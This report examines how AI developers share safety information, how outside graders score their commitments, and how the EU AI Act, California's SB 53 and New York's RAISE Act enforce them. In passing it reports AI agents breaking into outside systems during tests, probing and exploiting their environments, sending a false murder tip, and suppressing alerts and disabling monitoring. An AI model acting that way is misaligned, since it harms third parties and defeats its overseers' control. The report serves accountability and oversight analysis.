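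Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. The demand goes beyond every earlier pledge because it covers all AI companies, including those that never signed the September accord, and tells them to comply "immediately". But it is a statement by officials, and the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October.

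That meeting adopted the task force's charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the reporting system. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

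"Jailbreaks" could be a very large category. People constantly try to get around the safeguards of popular chatbots, and if companies had to report every success immediately, the government would receive far more reports than anyone could read. If companies had to report only jailbreaks that work repeatedly on dangerous subjects, there might be few enough reports for someone to act on.

The system also needs a rule for when the reporting clock starts. OpenAI's clock in July started on the 20th if the rule is that a company must be sure what happened, but earlier, perhaps much earlier, if staff only need good reason to suspect a problem, since OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach. Starting the clock early gives victims more time to protect themselves but produces more false alarms. A sensible compromise would be to require a brief notice when a company first suspects a problem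 and a full report later.

A harder problem is that a company can't report incidents it hasn't looked for. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it searched the records of 141,006 test runs, and the White House publicly rebuked it for its later disclosures. A rival that had never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly admitted such failures, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't mean they had had none. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

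If the government punishes late reports but not poor monitoring, it will mostly punish careful companies. It could avoid this by requiring companies to review the records of risky tests within a fixed time, say a week, and to report how many they reviewed. A report of no incidents would then be some evidence that none had occurred.

### Other developers

Rival developers have the most practical use for each other's safety information, since they run similar tests on similar models. By March 2025, all the members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), had signed an agreement on sharing it. The agreement covers information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

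The agreement doesn't cover companies outside the Forum. In 2025, these included xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers. The agreement was designed to make sharing easier, but the Forum's public description of it includes no commitment to share any particular finding by a deadline. Members don't publish what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often they share information.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about attempts to copy their models by training other models on large numbers of their answers. This is the best-known use of the Forum, and it addresses a threat to the members' business as well as to safety. All three companies lose money if the copying succeeds, so they have an obvious reason to cooperate. A company has less reason to share information about an embarrassing accident in its own laboratory,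 because doing so hurts the company and mostly helps its rivals.

The clearest example of one developer learning from another's accident came through a public announcement, without the Forum. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Because of that announcement, Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By 24 July it had found three break-ins of its own, the earliest from April.

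This is strong evidence that sharing incidents is useful. If OpenAI had warned other developers when its agents first began attacking the systems around them, Anthropic could have started its search weeks sooner. Such a warning would have fitted the Forum's agreement well. In its account, Anthropic credits the public announcement with prompting the search and mentions no private warning.

Companies also share information with each other through public reports. In a September report on how criminals and suspected state-backed groups had used Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it hoped other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Public reports are also available to companies outside the Forum, such as xAI and Mistral. But criminals can read them too, so companies have to leave out the details that other developers' security teams would most want.

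### Trusted researchers

Companies have promised researchers very little in their pledges. Under the Seoul commitments, a company need only explain how outsiders help to assess its models, and a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

In practice, a few researchers now see more company information than governments are known to see. After the July break-ins, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

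METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also assessed the Hugging Face incident. METR published its findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report, so readers could compare the two. Outside assessment of this kind is the closest thing to verification that the public has had in either company's case, but each company decided whether to allow it and which researchers to give access.

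Rep. Casar's letters show how an investigation could go further than a company's own account. In one, his office repeats a question that Anthropic had left unanswered, which is whether anyone at Anthropic or at the testing company Irregular saw unusual activity before 23 July. His office also asks whether anyone collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. Investigators who can read the logs and talk freely to staff should be able to answer these questions. Whether the public learns the answers depends on what the investigators are allowed to publish.

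Outsiders also share information with companies. In its account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes a public form for reporting security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw can easily report it, but has no comparable way to find out whether the company already knew about it.

### Before and during training

Most of the sharing described so far happens after a company finishes a model or after something goes wrong. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies share much more before they start training. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", so they should already have most of this information.

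Belfield's list has eight items:

1. when training will begin and end
2. how much computing it will use
3. what kinds of data the model will learn from, such as biological sequences
4. how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a threshold
5. how the company will watch for dangerous abilities during training
6. where the computers are, who owns them and how they get their power
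7. how the company will protect the work from theft and sabotage
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Advance notice of a new model would give governments time to prepare. An institute that knows a model will be ready in June can keep staff free to test it, and a cyber agency can help protect the data centre before anyone tries to steal the model.

A government can also check the items against each other. Suppose a company says that it will run 100,000 chips for 90 days, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, which makes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. If the company has declared a total of 3 × 10²⁵, the government can ask why the figures differ by a factor of ten. It can also ask why the company expects no new dangerous abilities from a model that uses ten times the computing of its last one. A company could still lie, but it would have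 to lie consistently about several things, some of which (such as the power supply of a large data centre) outsiders can observe.

Belfield argues that sharing this information would be a small burden, because companies know it before they spend the money. That seems right for dates, chips and testers, but more doubtful for expected capability, since developers have often been surprised by their own models. A capability forecast would still be useful if the company later published it beside the actual result, because a record of poor forecasts would be a reason to test more often during training.

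The proposal suits a single large training run with a clear start and finish better than the long periods of reinforcement learning that now follow. OpenAI's investigation found that, over a single training run, its agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools didn't work. A form filled in before that run would not have revealed this, but a monthly report on OpenAI's monitoring results might have, if someone had looked for such behaviour.

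Companies can share this kind of information when they want to. In August 2026, for example, weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it might be Critical in cybersecurity.

### Which reasons cover which information

Developers have three main reasons for keeping safety information to themselves, and each justifies withholding only some of it.

The first reason is that the details could help someone do harm. This applies to instructions for a jailbreak that still works, an unrepaired software flaw, and exactly how a company guards its model weights, but not to the fact that an incident happened or the date the company told the victim. Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details to the government. The reason also weakens with time, because a description of a flaw is much less useful to attackers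 once everyone has repaired it.

Keeping dangerous knowledge from attackers can also keep it from defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack in July, the models' safety filters blocked its questions, so it had to use a model it could run itself. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those restrictions. Companies can share dangerous information with selected defenders in the same way, if they decide in advance who will receive it.

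The second reason companies withhold information is to protect trade secrets, which cover training data, methods, costs and planned release dates that could help a rival. The Seoul wording requires companies to weigh secrecy against the benefit to society, but each company makes that judgment itself and nobody checks it. Belfield notes an allegation that some developers keep quiet about their data because disclosure would reveal copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. If so, they are protecting themselves from critics rather than competitors, which is hardly what the Seoul exception for commercial information was meant for. Trade secrets are also a weak reason for withholding information from a government that can keep it confidential.

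The third reason is antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other. These limits matter most for costs, prices and release dates, and for any agreement to slow down together. Belfield argues that antitrust law shouldn't prevent a company from sharing information with the public or a government. This is mostly true, but companies can sometimes use public announcements of their plans to coordinate with rivals. Even with competitors, a company can share only what safety requires, or share it through a third party. For example, it could warn that agents have started to escape from a common type of test environment without mentioning prices or release dates. If companies are still nervous, the task force is in a good position to reassure them, because one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law.

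| Information | Could help an attacker | Trade secret | Antitrust problem if shared only with rivals | Who could still have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that still works | Yes | Rarely | No | Government, developers with the same weakness |
| Protection of model weights | Yes | Partly | Unlikely | Government, auditors |
| Training dates and computing | Slightly | Yes | Possibly | Government |
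| Training data | Sometimes | Yes | Possibly | Government, with a summary for the public |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Sometimes | Partly | Unlikely | Government, with a summary for the public |
| That an incident happened, and when | Rarely | No | No | Those affected first, then everyone |

The entries are judgements, and a company could reasonably dispute some of them. The last row is the hardest to dispute, though a company could reasonably argue for a short delay while a victim repairs its systems.

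Victims sometimes have their own reasons for wanting privacy. Anthropic withheld most transcripts of its models' July break-ins to protect the organisations attacked, and said it would work on releasing the transcripts. Protecting victims is a fair reason to remove names and passwords, but not to withhold everything else permanently. When a company withholds something, it could at least say which reason applies, who has received the full version, and when it will review the decision.

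## How do companies score when outsiders check their commitments?

Between February 2025 and July 2026, four outside groups published assessments of AI companies' safety commitments. OpenAI scored 83% in one and 33% in another, mainly because the graders measured different things. Between them, they looked at what companies disclosed, whether they had published a safety framework, how firmly they worded it, and what a panel of experts thought of each company overall. All four groups relied heavily on what the companies chose to make public.

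### Public evidence on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company does internal red-teaming or reports its model's limitations. It counts only evidence from documents that the companies themselves had released by the end of 2024, and excludes leaks and news reports.

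OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%) and Apple four (13%). Apple had much less time than the others, since it signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was about 53% (rounded to 54% in the abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues). That average is a poor guide to the leading developers, because the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten, which include Adobe and Salesforce, averaged 41%.

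| Commitment | Average | What explains the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the risks in the pledge |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen had joined a forum, but only two showed that they shared anything private with the government |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
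| Labelling AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies whose models don't make either got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its model could do, but fewer reported safety tests |

The figure for information sharing reflects the weak wording of the pledge. Every company got the point for belonging to a forum because all sixteen had joined a consortium run by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with the government, because they had agreed to let its AI Safety Institute test their models.

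The average score for protecting model weights has two figures because of Palantir, a data-analysis company. Wang and colleagues don't consider it a frontier developer, so they gave it full marks by default for protecting weights in their detailed scores. The average is 23% with those marks and 17% if Palantir gets a zero. Neither figure is ideal, and leaving Palantir out would give about 18%. The default marks affect Palantir's own result more, accounting for seven of the 14 indicators it satisfies in the detailed scores.

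The scoring also took a lot of judgement. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Two people choosing yes or no at random would agree on about 50%, so the researchers' initial agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a final score. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. That is a fair explanation, and it implies that the pledge itself makes compliance hard to judge.

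### What a zero means

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, done the work without telling anyone, or published something the researchers judged inadequate. Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got a zero for internal red-teaming because it hadn't shown that the exercises covered the right kinds of risk.

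A zero should count more against a company that had promised to publish something. Companies did promise to report publicly, so a missing report is good evidence of a broken promise. For model weights, they promised to protect the weights, not to describe the protection, and too much detail could help a thief. The low average therefore shows that most companies said very little about how they guard their weights, but it doesn't show that the weights were unguarded. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

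OpenAI's five zeros show how different the reasons can be:

- **Insider threats:** the researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect them.
- **Trust and safety staff:** they found that OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but no mention of a trust and safety team.
- **Intended uses:** OpenAI had listed what people may not do with its models, but not what the models are for.
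- **Limitations:** its system card for o1 discussed several safety problems without giving a full account of the model's limits.
- **Public understanding:** OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, which the researchers judged too narrow.

Only the zeros for intended uses and limitations come close to showing that OpenAI broke a promise, because it had agreed to report both. OpenAI may well have had a programme against insider threats without disclosing it. The researchers did know about the fund, but they gave a zero for public understanding because they didn't think the fund was enough.

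A point can be misleading too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that undermined it. They gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, doesn't grade how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose enough to judge. This avoids treating silence as neglect, but a company also loses nothing by staying silent. A separate mark for "not shown" would be more accurate than either approach and would let readers see how much of a low score came from missing evidence.

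### Who had published a safety framework

Outsiders can check much more easily whether a company has published a framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, reviewed the Seoul commitments when they fell due in February 2025. OpenAI easily met this part of the pledge because it already had a Preparedness Framework and had used it to assess o1 in 2024.

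*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories without a framework: Mistral AI, the three Chinese signatories, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The review is now mostly of historical interest, though the list of companies with frameworks has barely changed since. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

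The contents of companies' safety frameworks have changed more than the list of companies that have one. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but xAI dropped them from the final version, published in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A review that records only whether a framework exists would count the final version as progress, even though xAI had removed thresholds that its own model had already exceeded.

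### How firmly companies word their frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Frameworks were scored on each criterion from 0%, if they didn't mention the subject, to 100%. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, and within each group the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

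| Group of criteria | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median | Best of every company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The overall scores run from Cohere's 8% to Anthropic's 34%. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

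Scores in this assessment depend heavily on wording, so a company that says it "may consider" a pause scores lower than one that says it will pause. OpenAI did comparatively well at identifying risks because it separately tracks several abilities that could make autonomous AI dangerous, including self-replication and sandbagging. But every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it will tolerate, and nearly all scored zero for having a process to find kinds of danger they hadn't already thought of.

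The last column combines the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company has already put each of these practices in writing, which is evidence against the claim that firmer commitments are impractical. The gap is largest in governance, where companies could borrow from other industries. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. The 54% may be slightly too high, because taking the best of twelve scores favors any that the researchers marked too generously.

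OpenAI's 33% measures its written commitments against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, not the share of necessary safety work it does. They say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They graded whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good, so a company could do well on thresholds while setting them so high that no dangerous model would reach them. They also took each framework at face value, so a company that ignored its own policy would get the same score as one that followed it.

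Limiting the study to frameworks also changes the ranking. Meta scored 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%. Meta had described its threat scenarios in more detail, while Google DeepMind had used more phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The watchdog site AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### What a panel of experts thinks

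The Future of Life Institute's index is broader than the others and depends more on the graders' opinions. Its Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven outside experts in AI and governance. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's grade in a domain is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of the six domains.

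| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
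| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C seems to be right. A C+ starts at 2.3, and the institute evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ even though a B- starts at 2.7. OpenAI was therefore about 0.02 short of a C+. If all seven experts graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by raising OpenAI's grade in that domain by a single letter. The difference between a C and a C+ therefore doesn't mean much, though the difference between a C and a D+ does mean something.

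The other half of the overall grade comes from domains less related to the pledges: current harms, governance, and "existential safety", or plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. OpenAI's D+ for existential safety lowers its overall grade, and it would get at least a C+ on the three domains in the table alone. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) led with Anthropic's first place and the industry's failure to deal with "existential" threats. That failure may matter more than anything else in the index, but it doesn't show whether companies kept their promises.

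The five companies that answered the institute's survey are also the top five in the ranking. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also gives the experts more evidence to credit, and it is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. The evidence also ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's finding that Astra was Critical, and the White House accord. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and the next edition could look quite different.

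### Why OpenAI's results differ

| Assessment | What the graders examined | OpenAI's result | How a company could do better without making any model safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence on 30 indicators | 83% | Publish a page on intended uses |
| The Midas Project | Frameworks due in February 2025 | Already had a framework | Publish a vague framework |
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of the framework | 33% | Change "may" to "will" |
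| Future of Life Institute | Public evidence and survey answers | C | Publish the standing instructions given to its chatbot |

Some of the changes in the last column would still be worth making. A company that writes "will" is easier to hold to account, as long as someone can check whether it kept its word.

The results differ even on subjects that sound the same. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming because it had tested its models internally and externally for the risks in the pledge. The institute's experts thought OpenAI's testing was the broadest, but they gave it only a C+ for risk assessment. They wanted trials of how much a model helps real people, independent checks on the company's own tests, and a risk assessment before staff widely use a model. The 2023 commitments don't require any of these.

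OpenAI also got full marks for information sharing from Wang and colleagues, who looked for private exchanges with governments and other companies. The institute's domain of the same name is much wider and includes lobbying. Its experts criticised OpenAI for opposing a California safety bill and for changing its position on an Illinois one. Because the graders mostly assessed different things, the difference between 100% and B- doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had become more secretive.

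The assessments agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top and that even they have serious gaps. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the graders read many of the same company documents and the institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI. None of the graders could inspect the records needed to determine whether OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

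### The graders' interests and the companies' replies

Two of the four graders also campaign on AI policy. The Future of Life Institute organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and companies get credit in the institute's index for endorsing the statement. The institute also uses the index to argue that companies should promise to pause regardless of what their rivals do, which is a disputed policy. One of the index's seven experts, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

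The Midas Project has campaigned against OpenAI in particular, but this matters less for its review of the Seoul deadline, because anyone can check whether a company had published a framework. SaferAI discloses a different conflict of interest. It helped write G42's framework, which came third of the twelve with 24%.

Some evidence suggests that the institute's experts didn't simply reward their allies and punish their opponents. One of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework. The institute also publishes the evidence it gave the experts, which readers can consult if they distrust a grade.

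The companies generally describe their own record more favourably. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that they supported the voluntary approach. Eight of the sixteen signatories have published material on how they are meeting the pledge, but Wang and colleagues rejected some of the claims in these accounts. Meta said that it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. Meta has a reasonable case, since the pledge is worded loosely enough to support either reading. The researchers praised Anthropic for listing what it had done about each commitment, but didn't accept the list as proof that it had met them all.

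Grading companies on what they disclose can penalise those that disclose more. OpenAI was the only company to explain in the institute's survey how outside testing fitted in with internal use, and the institute criticised it because the testing had finished too late. The criticism was fair, but companies that didn't mention the timing avoided it. Unless graders mark a missing answer at least as harshly as a bad one, a company's safest response to the next survey is to say less.

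## Can laws or a common standards body make companies do what they agreed to?

Outside graders can embarrass a company, but they can't order it to publish a report or fine it for breaking its own rules. Governments can now do some of this under the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three laws leave companies to write most of the rules they must follow. Several executives and researchers have proposed that a common body write the rules instead, or at least check that companies follow them.

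### The three laws compared

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers of risk, under the Code | The developer describes how it sets them | The developer describes "in detail" how it sets them |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art methods throughout the model's life | A published summary by the day of release | The same |
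| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who writes the content | Independent experts led the Code, and developers write their own frameworks | The developer | The developer, plus any rules from a new state office |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The new office and the state attorney general |
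| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Enforced from | 2 August 2026 (2027 for older models) | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Most duties in the two American laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws' compute threshold is also ten times the EU's, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. The 10,000 chips that would pass the EU threshold in 29 days would take about 290 days to pass the American one.

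### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers can use the Code, which is optional, to show that they comply, or they can show it in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

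The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, they say they have experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The Code is the only one of these texts in which outsiders wrote much of the technical content. The experts decided, for example, that a company's risk tiers must be measurable, though companies still choose the tiers.

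Signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This wording means nobody has to amend the Code when a test becomes too easy. For example, a company that still tested its models on hacking puzzles would struggle to call that state of the art once the models had solved nearly all of them. But the company and the regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is, and in a field this young both could have reasonable arguments.

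Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. For models that were already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains. The recall power, which neither American law includes, comes closer than anything else in the three laws to the Seoul promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

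### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, lists ten subjects that the framework must cover. They include how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own staff's use of a model. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it uses them only in exceptional cases.

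California's law itself sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that plans only for disasters on that scale would leave out many that the law covers.

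The clearest duties concern publication. By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

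Nobody outside a company has to check that it follows its framework. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill required companies to have an independent audit every year from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general, and to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators dropped both requirements. The attorney general therefore has to learn of a breach from a whistleblower, an investigation or the company's own publications.

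### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, often word for word, but is stricter in several places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is more precise about when that period starts. It starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't gain time by putting off its conclusion.

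The larger difference is that New York will have a new office, funded by large developers, within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. A company also needs the office's agreement to report on internal use on any schedule other than every three months, whereas in California the company can choose another schedule itself. If the office uses its powers, it could become something close to a specialist regulator. It could also do very little, because the law mostly sets out what it "may" do.

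New York legislators have also considered the audit that California dropped. Under a bill published by the New York State Senate, a developer would hire third-party verifiers to confirm that it was following its own framework. The developer would decide what the framework contains.

The federal government may override both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 provides that federal law prevails. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws but, as Gallagher notes, proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks, independent verification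 or minimum standards in their place.

### Which broken promises the laws would catch

Late reports are the easiest violations to catch. In 2025, xAI and Google published model cards weeks after releasing the models. A large developer that did this today would be breaking California law if the model was above the compute threshold. Missing reports on updated models are harder to catch, because the law requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each company's framework explains how the company decides what counts as substantial. Even under this law, Google could have argued that its improved Deep Think mode didn't need a new report.

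A company that breaks its own clear rule is also easy to catch. When xAI ignored its 50% limit on dishonesty, it broke only a voluntary policy. If it broke a similar limit in its legally required framework today, California could fine it. The law is less useful when a rule is unclear, because the company can defend itself with the reading that suits it. For example, there was a dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

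The incident rules would not have covered most of the events of 2026. Under both state laws, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or when Anthropic's models applied for visas and sent a false murder tip. These events don't clearly fit the other categories either. KQED described the OpenAI case at the time as having slipped past California's law.

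One category of incident that companies must report is a model deceiving them to get around their controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In October 2026 OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It may have had to report this to California, but the public cannot check because the law keeps incident reports confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

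The laws also don't stop a company from weakening its promises. Under SB 53 a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause would have been legal even if that promise had been in its California framework.

California's maximum fine, $1 million per violation, is small compared with a leading company's revenue. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year by early 2026. At that rate, the company took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $600 million. A fine in California therefore matters mostly as an official finding that the company broke the law, which could hurt it with customers and investors. The fine itself is too small to make delaying a launch the cheaper option.

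### Anthropic's two policies

On 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting the Responsible Scaling Policy it had been refining since 2023. It kept the older policy voluntary.

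Gallagher calls the new document "significantly thinner". She says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Only the vague policy has legal force, not the one with the detailed promises. Gallagher expects other companies to do the same, since Anthropic is supposed to be the careful one.

Anthropic describes the framework more favourably. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it explains the company's tiers and its "approach to mitigations". Anthropic says it will use the framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the voluntary policy will describe what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. This is a reasonable way to use two documents, because a company that risked a fine for every missed target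 would set fewer ambitious ones.

But Anthropic had also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition grew. About two months later, it removed its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy. It did so openly and explained the change at length, so its statement about SB 53 still holds. The law didn't apply to the promise, which had never been in the document that the law covers.

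SB 53 gives every company an incentive to write a vague framework, because a detailed one creates more ways to break the law and either satisfies the duty to publish. OpenAI also has a compliance document separate from its Preparedness Framework. New York's requirement to describe everything "in detail" could reduce this problem if the new office is willing to reject a framework that lacks detail.

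The law has some reach over the voluntary policies, because SB 53 bans a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. A company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could be fined for the claim, but not for ignoring the policy.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed the company at the end of that month. It was also monitoring the rest of the industry (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)).

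The title page of the complaint cites two older and much more general laws instead of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers activities that interfere with the rights of a community or a large number of people. The state may still be able to use SB 53, since a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

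California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and of misleading people by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control and constant monitoring.

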